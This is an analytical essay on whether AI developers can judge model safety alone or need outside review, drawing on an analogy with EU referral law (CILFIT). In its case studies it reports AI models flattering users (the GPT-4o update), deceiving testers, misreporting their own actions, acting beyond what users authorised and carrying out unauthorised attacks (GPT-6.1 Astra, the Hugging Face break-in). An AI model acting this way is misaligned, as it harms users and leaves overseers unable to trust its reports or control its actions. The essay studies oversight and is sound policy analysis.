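A developer can check its own judgement by having a second team argue against the first. Colleagues who comment on Anthropic's draft risk reports are supposed to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive sees their comments. The Forum also describes internal assessors who use their own methods and are sufficiently independent of the staff who ran the original tests. Such a team might notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. But it will miss errors that both teams share, and executives can go ahead despite a good criticism.

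Internal auditors compare what the company says with what it does. An auditor could have found the fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms by sending each one a forbidden question and seeing whether anything blocked it. The fault lasted about eleven months, so insiders' access to the evidence is not enough unless someone thinks to look.

Directors can resist pressure that an employee cannot, because they do not build the models and can dismiss a chief executive. Anthropic's board receives the internal criticism along with the approved risk report, so directors can see whether the executives ignored a serious objection. But they normally see the criticism only after the decision, and those without technical training may need the same executives to tell them which objections are serious.

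Letting many employees read the unredacted report helps because knowledge in a large company is spread across many people. An engineer who ran the contractor platforms might have spotted a false statement about them that no author or executive would have questioned. But with 200 readers, each may assume that somebody else has checked. Employees who own shares also stand to gain from a release, just as the executives do.

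With a protected channel for dissent, employees can report bad news without going through a manager who would rather not hear it. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The company promises to protect people who report and to update the board every quarter. But the channel is for breaches of the policy, so it isn't meant for an employee who thinks Anthropic followed its policy and still got the answer wrong.

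Channels like this also work only if staff trust them. In October 2026, three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", the Los Angeles Times reported. Their statement does not establish why they lost their jobs, but colleagues who believe it may be slower to speak up.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had internal checks in place in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update reached users despite these checks.

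The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so they did not cover flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Experienced employees talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.

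OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite testers' vague unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the metrics ahead of the testers' judgement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* took the episode as a sign that OpenAI had released the update too early.

The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and testing. One reason to give the testers' impressions more weight was that they did not depend on those ratings.

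The case raises a problem for the argument from knowledge, because people inside OpenAI had noticed something and the company misjudged how much it mattered. Knowing the model even better might not have helped. But an outside reviewer might not have done better, since one who saw only the test results would have seen the same good numbers. OpenAI reserved external red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for frontier models and risky new products, and this was one of a series of updates to an existing model.

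OpenAI did correct the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could also offer a probable cause within days, which outsiders could hardly have done without the training records. But this worked because OpenAI could reverse the update, whereas a company cannot take back instructions for making a weapon once somebody has them.

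### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI at first used its tests for deception more to track progress than to stop launches. It later promised that deception and unreliability could block a release, even if the only evidence was people's impressions. By the time of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it also had an alignment evaluation that could prevent employees from using a model internally.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI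 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the model also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

The model was also less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between this persistence and staying within what the user has authorised. An agent that gets past obstacles is more useful, but the user wants some of those obstacles to stay. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

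The best evidence for trusting a developer's judgement is probably that OpenAI gave up a major launch the day before its developer conference because of its own tests, without any regulator ordering it to. It made a similar sacrifice in August, when it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

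However, one correct refusal does not show how often the tests miss something. Even a company that catches only one dangerous model in ten will have a case like this. Jain's statement gave neither the model's scores nor the level it had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. The decision also came about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. A related tendency was already public. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

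### What the developer stands to gain

The main objection to letting developers settle safety questions themselves is that they gain from a favourable answer, since a release brings in revenue and a delay gives rivals time. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. Both companies may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards, but investors and the public had little to go on beyond each company's word.

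Competition can also affect the standard itself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. Such pressures can matter even if nobody lies, because staff who hope to release a model may run one more test after a bad result and stop after a good one.

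Sacks replies that a company also has a great deal to lose. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes unpredictable models. After the Hugging Face break-in, he argued, it was good business to give up some power for reliability. Legal pressure will also grow in Europe, where EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). An injured person will then have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

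The reply works well for GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold Astra back. The reply works poorly for the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $2 billion from a release that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times what the company would earn. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million and the release still looks profitable.

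Reputation is also a limited check because it suffers only when people find out about a mistake. Users could see for themselves that GPT-4o had started flattering them, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Claude's users, however, could not have seen that the filters were off on a platform for contractors.

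## The case for deciding alone only when the answer is clear

A company that gains from a favourable answer may still be right, and some safety questions are too easy to be worth an outsider's time. For example, a company does not need virologists to confirm that a speech transcription program cannot plan an epidemic. Because of such cases, the middle view allows a decision-maker to answer alone when the answer is clear, but requires them to refer any other question to someone else. This keeps scarce reviewers for the questions where they might change the outcome.

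The middle view depends on what "clear" means. If it only means that the developer feels sure, the view is no different from trusting the developer, and OpenAI felt sure enough of its GPT-4o update to release it. The view therefore needs a test that lets someone who took no part in the decision read the reasons and tell whether the answer was clear. The EU Code's exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one partly provides such a test, but the Code dates only from 2025. European judges have worked with a standard for when an answer is clear enough since 1982, and they have argued openly about whether anyone can follow it.

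### Why the highest courts must ask

Judges in every EU country apply EU law, often in ordinary disputes about wages, customs duties or residence permits. A judge who is unsure what an EU rule means can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Court answers only that question, in a ruling that binds other courts too, and the national judge then decides the case.

Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, most national courts may choose whether to refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, but a court whose decisions nobody can appeal "shall" refer it. The article lists no exceptions. The stricter rule makes sense because a higher court can correct a lower court's mistake, but no court in the country can correct the highest one. If it misread an EU rule, lower courts would follow, and the same rule could come to mean one thing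 in Italy and another in Denmark.

### The three exceptions in CILFIT

The Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), usually known as CILFIT, established when a final court may decide a question of European law alone. Italian textile firms had paid a health inspection charge of 700 lire on every 100 kilograms of imported wool and argued that they owed 70. On appeal they also relied on a European regulation that banned such charges on certain animal products. The health ministry replied that the regulation so obviously did not cover wool that Italy's Court of Cassation had no need to consult the Court of Justice. The firms answered that a final court had to refer the question however obvious the answer looked. The Court of Cassation then asked the Court of Justice whether it had to refer a question only when there was reasonable doubt about the answer.

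The Court of Justice held that a final court may decline to refer in three situations:

- The question is irrelevant, because no possible answer could affect the outcome of the case.
- The Court of Justice has already answered it, either in a materially identical case or in earlier decisions that settled the same point of law.
- The correct application of EU law is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt. This is acte clair.

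The Court of Justice allows national judges to rely on acte clair only if they are convinced that the courts of the other member states, and the Court itself, would find the answer just as obvious. They must also remember that all language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, that its terms may not mean what they mean in national law, and that each provision has to fit with EU law as a whole.

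The European Commission had earlier described a less demanding standard that let judges decide for themselves if the answer was obvious to "any lawyer with a modicum of experience". An Italian judge could meet it by imagining a competent Italian colleague. The Court's condition makes the same judge consider how a Danish court would read the Danish text, and people with a different language and training are more likely to notice a second meaning.

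A court covered by an exception does not have to refer the question, but it may still do so if it thinks that best.

### When other courts have disagreed

A final court can be certain and still be wrong, as Portugal's Supreme Court was in a dispute over the closure of the charter airline Air Atlantis. When the airline closed in 1993, 97 people lost their jobs. Its main shareholder, the Portuguese airline TAP, began operating some of its flights, using four of its aeroplanes. An EU directive protects workers' rights when one employer transfers a business to another, so the workers' claim depended on whether this was a "transfer of a business". A Lisbon labour court decided that it was and ordered TAP to take the workers back, but the court of appeal overturned this. In 2009 the Supreme Court also ruled against the workers. Several of them had asked it to consult the Court of Justice, but it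 saw no material doubt about the law.

The workers then sued the Portuguese state. In Ferreira da Silva e Brito, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that there had been a transfer and that the Supreme Court should have asked it for a ruling. *The Portuguese State will have to pay compensation* (2015), the Court's press release on the judgment, gives two signs of doubt that counted against the Supreme Court. Lower courts had reached conflicting decisions on what a transfer was, and courts in several member states had often had trouble with the concept. Anyone could check both facts without knowing how confident the Portuguese judges had been.

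On the same day, however, the Court of Justice was much more lenient in a Dutch tax case, X and van Dijk. A lower Dutch court had already referred the same legal question to the Court, which suggests that at least one court found it difficult. The Court held that the Dutch Supreme Court could still consider the answer clear and did not have to wait for the reply to the lower court. Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021*, found the two judgments hard to reconcile. (An Advocate General gives the Court non-binding advice before it rules.) Bobek saw no good reason to treat disagreement between countries as more important than disagreement within one, though that distinction may explain the different outcomes.

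Conflicting opinions are good evidence of doubt because they exist before the decision. The Court has also used weaker evidence. In 2018 it held that France had broken EU law because its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, had not referred a tax question. The Court inferred reasonable doubt partly because its own later interpretation differed from the French one. Millet (2022), in *Cilfit Still Fits*, calls this assessment "perplexing". It is also unfair, because a court deciding whether to refer a question cannot use the answer it would have received. A standard that counts an answer as clear only if it later proves correct gives no guidance to anyone who still has to decide.

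### The objection that nobody can apply the test

Bobek's main complaint was that CILFIT's test for acte clair does not work. If the test is a checklist, no court can complete it, because a judge would have to know the state of EU law as a whole and compare the law in every official language (seven in 1982, 24 now). Nils Wahl, an earlier Advocate General, thought finding a true acte clair was about as likely as meeting a unicorn. If the test is only a set of suggestions, a court can choose the ones that suit it, and punishing a court for choosing wrongly becomes arbitrary.

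Some of the test's conditions are also impossible to meet, and outsiders cannot verify whether a judge was really "convinced" that foreign courts would agree. Bobek thought this came from a mismatch between the duty and its exceptions. The duty exists to keep the law uniform across Europe's many courts, but the acte clair exception depends on how convinced one court is about one case.

According to Bobek, national courts dealt with the problem by not following CILFIT. French supreme courts, for instance, often asked whether a question raised a "serious difficulty", a much looser standard. He thought this was just as well, because the Court of Justice would be overwhelmed if every final court applied the test literally. A very strict standard for AI could be evaded in the same way. If developers may decide alone only when no conceivable doubt remains, and this would send every question to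 a handful of reviewers, companies and regulators will probably find a way round the rule, and nobody will know what standard they are using instead.

Bobek proposed a different test. A final court would have to refer a case to the Court of Justice if the case raised a general question about what EU law means, if there was objectively more than one reasonably possible answer, and if the Court's existing rulings did not supply one. The final court would consider whether there were plausible alternative answers, from the parties, other courts or its own reading, rather than how confident it was in its own. It would have to consider any disagreement that someone had pointed out, but it would not have to search Europe for more.

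This would be easier to check, although much would depend on how courts interpret "reasonably". A court that wants to avoid a referral can still call the rival reading unreasonable, but it then has to make a claim about a particular reading that critics can answer. It doesn't have to do that when it only declares itself convinced.

The Court of Justice responded in October 2021 in Consorzio Italian Management. It kept the three exceptions and did not adopt Bobek's test, but it made acte clair easier to apply. Millet reports that national courts no longer have to examine every language version, and need only consider differences they know about, especially those the parties have pointed out. A second possible reading also doesn't create reasonable doubt if the national court does not find it sufficiently plausible.

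A final court that knows of conflicting lines of rulings, within or between countries, must be "particularly vigilant", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021). Disagreement therefore calls for care but does not by itself require a referral, and a court may still conclude that other courts are plainly wrong.

Millet had helped to prepare Bobek's draft, but he defends the Court's decision to keep CILFIT. He argues that courts knew the exceptions, that a complete revision could have caused disruption, and that the exceptions' flexibility had not stopped national courts from sending many questions. He concedes that a paradox remains. A national judge has to interpret the law as the Court of Justice would to know that it would find an answer obvious, and a judge who can do this reliably hardly needs the Court's help.

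### The duty to give reasons

The most important change in 2021 was that final courts must now give reasons when they decline to refer, showing which of the three exceptions applies. Millet argues that this changes what others can enforce, because it is hard to prove that a court should have felt more doubt but fairly easy to see that it gave no explanation, or one that misstated the earlier rulings. He thinks this may make it easier for people harmed by a faulty refusal to claim damages.

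On 24 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified in *Remling* how much explanation the duty requires. A Moroccan man whose wife and children were Dutch had applied to live in the Netherlands. The authorities refused because he already had a residence permit in Spain. His appeal reached the Dutch Council of State, which thought earlier EU rulings had settled the legal point. Dutch law allowed the Council to dismiss an immigration appeal with a standard statement that the appeal raised no question needing an answer and that no further reasons were needed.

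The Council of State's immigration chamber used this power to give summary reasoning in 85% of the 11,047 judgments on the merits it delivered from 2020 to 2023. The Council said that it always examined an appeal fully, even if the text of the judgment did not show it, and that the lower court had already given a full judgment. It received many requests for a referral, some with no explanation, and replying to each in terms of the three exceptions would take a lot of time.

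These figures do not show whether any of the judgments were wrong, or how many raised a real question of EU law. Nobody outside the court could find out, because a judge who had overlooked the EU question could sign the same paragraph as one who had studied it for a week.

The Court of Justice held that a final court may keep its reasons short but must explain, "specifically and concretely", why an exception applies. It must do so whenever a party relies on EU law, even if nobody has asked for a referral. The final court may adopt a lower court's reasons only if those reasons explain why an exception applies.

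How much a national court must explain depends on the exception it relies on. If a question is irrelevant, a brief reason will usually do. If the Court of Justice has already answered a materially identical question, the national court may simply cite that ruling. It may need to explain more if the earlier case was different but settled the same point. It will generally have to explain more for acte clair too, including why it is convinced that other final courts and the Court of Justice would find the answer equally obvious, though it does not have to prove in detail that they would agree.

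This is a sensible way to divide the work. Explaining a decision takes little effort when the decision-maker relies on something others can look up, and more effort the more the decision depends on its own judgement. A court with thousands of cases can still deal with the easy ones in a sentence or two. Written reasons cannot guarantee that a judge thought the matter through, since people can write good reasons for a decision they have already made. But a false sentence about a particular case is easier to catch than a standard paragraph that would fit any case.

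### Whether people can tell when something is clear

American courts have argued for more than two centuries about how clear a text must be to count as "clear". According to *How Clear is "Clear"?*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, the idea that plain words leave a judge nothing to interpret goes back to Chief Justice Marshall in 1805. Whether a law is clear often decides who gets to interpret it. For forty years, judges generally had to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, but they followed their own reading if the statute was clear. The Supreme Court ended this practice in Loper Bright (2024). As Capps (2025) explains, the majority held that every statute has a single best meaning, however impenetrable it looks, while the dissenters thought that Congress's instructions sometimes don't provide an answer. There is also a dispute about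 whose doubt matters. *Clarity Doctrines*, in the University of Chicago Law Review, distinguishes an "internal" assessment, which concerns an interpreter's confidence in their own answer, from an "external" one, and argues that the right standard depends on what a legal rule is for. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, adds that courts have an incentive not to find ambiguity, because finding it often triggers consequences and makes it harder to present a result as inevitable.

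CILFIT relies on the hope that judges will be more careful if they have to think about what other people would find obvious. Experiments with law students give this some support. *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 of them about the meaning of statutes. Their policy preferences strongly influenced their answers when they said whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, but this bias did not appear when they said whether other readers would agree on its meaning.

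The same researchers, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, then studied interpretation itself in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011). They surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. The students read ambiguous statutes with facts taken from Supreme Court cases. In one case, a man had offered to trade his gun for cocaine, and a federal law lengthened the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug offence. After learning what each side argued, the students said which outcome they preferred as policy, ignoring the text, and then which reading was better, ignoring their preference.

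The researchers varied the second question. Some students chose the reading they thought best fitted the ordinary meaning, others said what the drafters had probably intended, and others said which reading ordinary readers of English would choose. The students' preferences affected all three kinds of answer, though less so when the question was about ordinary readers. For example, students who wanted the man to get a longer sentence tended to think that trading a gun was "using" it.

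Another result is less encouraging for CILFIT. Some students also predicted which reading a court would prefer, and they tended to choose the one they wanted to win. The researchers found no simple wording of the question that would remove this bias. A judge who has to decide whether foreign courts would find an answer obvious is much closer to predicting courts than to imagining ordinary readers. In a related study, *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) found that people who interpreted contracts overestimated how many others shared their reading.

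None of this directly shows how judges behave, because students in a survey have less training than judges and no responsibility for the result. But the experiments suggest that imagining other people's views is better than consulting only one's own, though still a poor substitute for asking them. A developer that believes its conclusion is obvious could send the evidence, without the conclusion, to five outside specialists and see whether they all reach the same one. This would take much less time than a full review. If one specialist disagreed, the developer would know that the answer was not obvious.

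### The exceptions applied to a new AI model

The Court of Justice wrote the exceptions for judges, but by analogy they can help AI developers decide whether an old assessment covers a new model, a question they face at almost every release. Suppose outside experts examined a model in spring and agreed that it could not guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. By autumn the developer has a successor and wants to release it without asking them again.

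The question would be irrelevant if no answer could change what the developer had to do. Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 comes close. The company applied the safeguards for that threshold to Mythos 5.1 without deciding whether the model had crossed it, so the answer made no difference to whether those safeguards were required. Whether the safeguards worked was still an open question, and it became more important. A company could abuse this exception by deciding to release a model and then calling every question irrelevant because no answer would change its plans. In court, the law determines what follows from each answer. A developer would need a published rule that did the same, and relevance would have to depend on that rule, not on the company's intentions.

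The spring review may already have answered the question about the autumn model. If the new version is the same model running on faster chips, with the same safeguards and tools, the developer could cite that review with little further explanation. If it has had further training on scientific papers, the question has changed, and the developer should explain why the old result still holds. It might list the tests it repeated, the results and any new abilities that could matter.

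Under CILFIT, a national court may treat a question as already answered only if the Court of Justice has ruled on it, so the national court's own earlier judgment is not enough. By analogy, an AI developer may rely on an earlier external review but not on its own earlier determination. This would rule out some current practice. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating. Under this rule, that comparison would excuse Anthropic from a new review only if outsiders had already examined the Fable 5 rating.

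Without an earlier review to cite, the developer would have to show that its answer left no reasonable doubt and that other competent assessors would also find it obvious. The transcription program would easily meet this standard. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 would not, because the chemistry experts who tested the model had disagreed widely about it. Outside researchers thought the conclusion was probably right, but that would not make it clear enough for Anthropic to decide alone.

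A developer could not ignore contrary evidence either. If a government institute had reported that the autumn model did worryingly well on a virology task, the developer might still be justified in rejecting the result, for example because the institute had used a faulty scoring program, but it would have to identify the fault. If it knew that its own specialists disagreed, it should have to say so, since their disagreement is a sign of doubt that outsiders cannot otherwise see.

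Remling suggests that the written decision should be specific to the release. A statement such as "We found no material change in biological risk" has the same flaw as the Dutch standard paragraph, because it could accompany any release. A specific statement would name the earlier review, describe what had changed since, and explain why those changes did not matter. For a minor update, this might take half a page.

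EU law also excludes one kind of question from the exceptions. As Bobek explains, a national court that doubts whether an EU law is valid must refer the question to the Court of Justice, because only that court may strike the law down. Under a similar version of the middle view, regulators might let AI developers decide most clear questions alone but name a few that always go to outsiders, such as whether a model can help cause a pandemic.

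### Where the analogy fails

A developer may earn billions from one answer and lose months from the other, while a judge earns the same salary whichever side wins. Courts have misused acte clair even without money at stake. Bobek recounts that French courts first used the doctrine to take the power to interpret treaties from the foreign minister. If judges stretch the idea of clarity to protect their authority, and students with nothing to gain read their preferences into a statute, a company deciding on its own product will probably do worse. A clear-enough standard may still be useful for AI, but this is a reason to let someone other than the developer decide whether it has been met, at least in a sample of cases.

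The parties to a court case also know about the decision and have a reason to challenge it. The Air Atlantis workers knew that the Supreme Court had refused to refer their question, their lawsuit depended on the answer, and they could sue the state afterwards. Even so, the Court of Justice did not rule in their favour until 22 years after they had lost their jobs. The people whom a dangerous model might harm usually do not know that a developer has made a decision that affects them. The duty to give reasons works in court because the losing side reads the reasons and looks for mistakes. A developer's reasons will get the same scrutiny only if a law or policy appoints someone with the same motive to read them.

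The most important difference is that authority can settle a legal question but not what a model can do. The Court of Justice's ruling that the events at Air Atlantis could count as a transfer of a business became the law, and even critics of its reasoning had to follow it. If a panel wrongly declares a model unable to help make a virus, the model is as dangerous as before and may be more likely to reach the public. An earlier review therefore deserves less trust than an earlier judgment. A judgment holds until a court or legislature changes the law, but a safety finding can be overturned at any time by a new experiment or by a user who finds a better way to prompt the model.

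Agreement also counts for less among AI laboratories than among courts. The duty to refer exists mainly to keep the law uniform, so its purpose is mostly achieved if every court in Europe reads a rule the same way, even if a better reading is possible. Five laboratories that all consider a model harmless may have relied on the same benchmark, and if that benchmark misses a dangerous ability, all five are wrong.

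## The case for outside review whatever the developer's confidence

If developers must seek outside review only when an answer is unclear, a benchmark that misleads all of them won't trigger a review, because none of them will have doubts. Some researchers therefore want outsiders to check important safety conclusions however sure the developer is. Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for this in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* while experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice. They wanted third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code is looser, because it also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer".

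### Why doubt is a poor trigger

Suppose a developer reaches 100 safety conclusions and calls 80 of them clear and 20 unclear. Four of the clear conclusions and five of the unclear ones are wrong. The developer is quite good at judging when to be confident, since its unclear conclusions are five times as likely to be wrong. But if it sends only those for outside review, reviewers cannot catch the four errors among the clear ones. Those four may also do more harm, because a developer that feels sure has no reason to add safeguards. Developers often add them when in doubt, as Anthropic did for CB-1.

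Anthropic was confident that blocking classifiers were on for its contractor platforms, and it was wrong. Neither a stricter definition of "clear" nor a duty to give written reasons would have helped, because the staff would have written in good faith that the classifiers were on. An outsider who asked for the classifiers' logs might have discovered that there were none.

Outside review is useful even if outsiders are worse at the job than the developer's staff, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose the staff miss a dangerous ability one time in ten and outside reviewers miss it three times in ten. If the misses are unrelated, both groups miss it three times in 100. Outsiders can be confidently wrong too, but that doesn't justify an endless series of checks. A third group as good as the second would lower the rate to about one in 100, a much smaller gain, so at some point another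 check isn't worth the effort.

But if the outsiders only rerun the developer's benchmark, they miss the same problems, and the combined miss rate stays close to one in ten. Default review is therefore worth much more when reviewers can design their own tests. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect outsiders with good access to reduce false negatives by exposing blind spots and badly set thresholds. They also expect fewer false alarms, which would benefit the developer.

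### Conflict of interest and public trust

Testing an AI model leaves a lot to the tester's discretion, including how to word the prompts and how much effort to put in. Soder and Oueslati think this makes a conflict of interest especially damaging. They point out that EU law requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly audits of very large online platforms. The comparison supports independent review, but it is a weaker guide to method because boiler inspectors, unlike AI testers, have a settled standard to follow.

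The financial pressure is also growing. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. A company that must pay for its computers whether or not it releases a model has a strong reason not to pause. Its safety conclusions may still be right, but outsiders learn little from its stated confidence, because a company with excellent evidence and a company under pressure would both say they were confident.

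Publishing all the evidence would be useful, but some of it could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that this is why it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Businesses that build on the models also have an interest in outside review. A carmaker can usually make its suppliers provide certificates, but a small European firm has to accept a large AI company's terms, according to Soder and Oueslati.

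In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, she writes, and developers may have trained their models to do well on alignment tests. Without a standard to audit against, the public would be trading the developer's opaque judgement for the auditor's, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public.

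Her objection is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as a certificate, but reviewers can still bring out evidence that a company would not have collected or published. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to do this by examining whether training hides signs of worse misalignment, whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI abilities.

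### What reviewers need

How much a reviewer can find depends on their access to the model. With "black-box" access, a reviewer can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, the reviewer can examine all the model's internal activity and train the model further. Suppose a model does badly on a virology test. The answers alone may not show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Its chain of thought might reveal this, and a little extra training might bring out an ability that prompting did not.

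Evaluators also need to know how the developer ran its own tests and which safeguards were on, and they need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 business days. A few days may be enough to run an existing test but not to design, debug and repeat a new one.

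Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability needs grey-box access. White-box access might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. This is a sensible way to limit the burden of default review, because the depth of a review depends on what has changed and what is at stake, not on the developer's confidence.

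Deeper access makes leaks more dangerous, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms. Evaluators can also work through an interface that never gives them the model itself. These measures take up the company's staff time, though standard terms would save negotiating each review from scratch.

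METR wants private interviews with staff because documents don't record everything staff know. Employees "help you find your blind spots", says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR also wants timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

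Independent funding for outside review is hard to arrange. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator whose client can end the contract has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment for its assessments. But it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company gives it access, so critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that it can be a real check on Anthropic. A public body that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would address both problems.

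The cost of outside review is small for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or about 0.4% of its average yearly computing commitment on the figures above.

### METR inside Anthropic

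An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Embedding could reduce delay, because an evaluator who has watched a model during training already knows something about it when the company wants to release it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says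 it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are much better than the companies first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

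Redactions can still remove the evidence readers most need. In November METR published a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own work. That may be a good reason to redact it, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger, but readers had to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. METR is more credible than Anthropic here because it gains less from a reassuring answer, but other scientists cannot check the redacted evidence.

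Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. It is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- The middle tier provides more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge in public.
- METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

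SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's policy does not normally require outside review on this subject, so the company is doing more than it has to, but it can stop SecureBio from publishing unwelcome findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

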